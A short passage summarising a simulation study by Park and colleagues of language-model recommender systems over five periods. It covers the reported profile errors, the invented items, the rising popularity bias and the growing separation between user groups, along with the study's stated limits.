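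Park and colleagues simulated five periods with data on films, books and local businesses. In the main simulations, users consumed everything the system recommended, and the system retrained on the resulting data. They describe this as a stress test, not a realistic deployment.

Many of the user descriptions were wrong from the start. A language model that inferred film viewers' occupations from what they had watched was wrong 93% of the time. It labeled many people film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the data. The error rate stayed above 93% in later periods, so the loop did not correct the errors. A system that generated recommendations directly also invented items, at rates from 4% for films to 13% for businesses.

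Systems that used language models for profiles or extra training data recommended items that were more popular than those users had chosen, and this gap generally grew over the five periods. The system that generated recommendations directly showed little or no gap at first, possibly because its invented items made the lists look more varied.

The distance between two groups of film viewers grew from 3.73 to 9.29 in that system's learned user vectors. Part of this increase could come from the method, because Park and colleagues chose the groups by their final positions and then traced them back. LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed much less separation under the same procedure, which suggests that the language-model system caused some of the increase. But the simulated users accepted every recommendation, so the result doesn't show that real people's tastes would separate.
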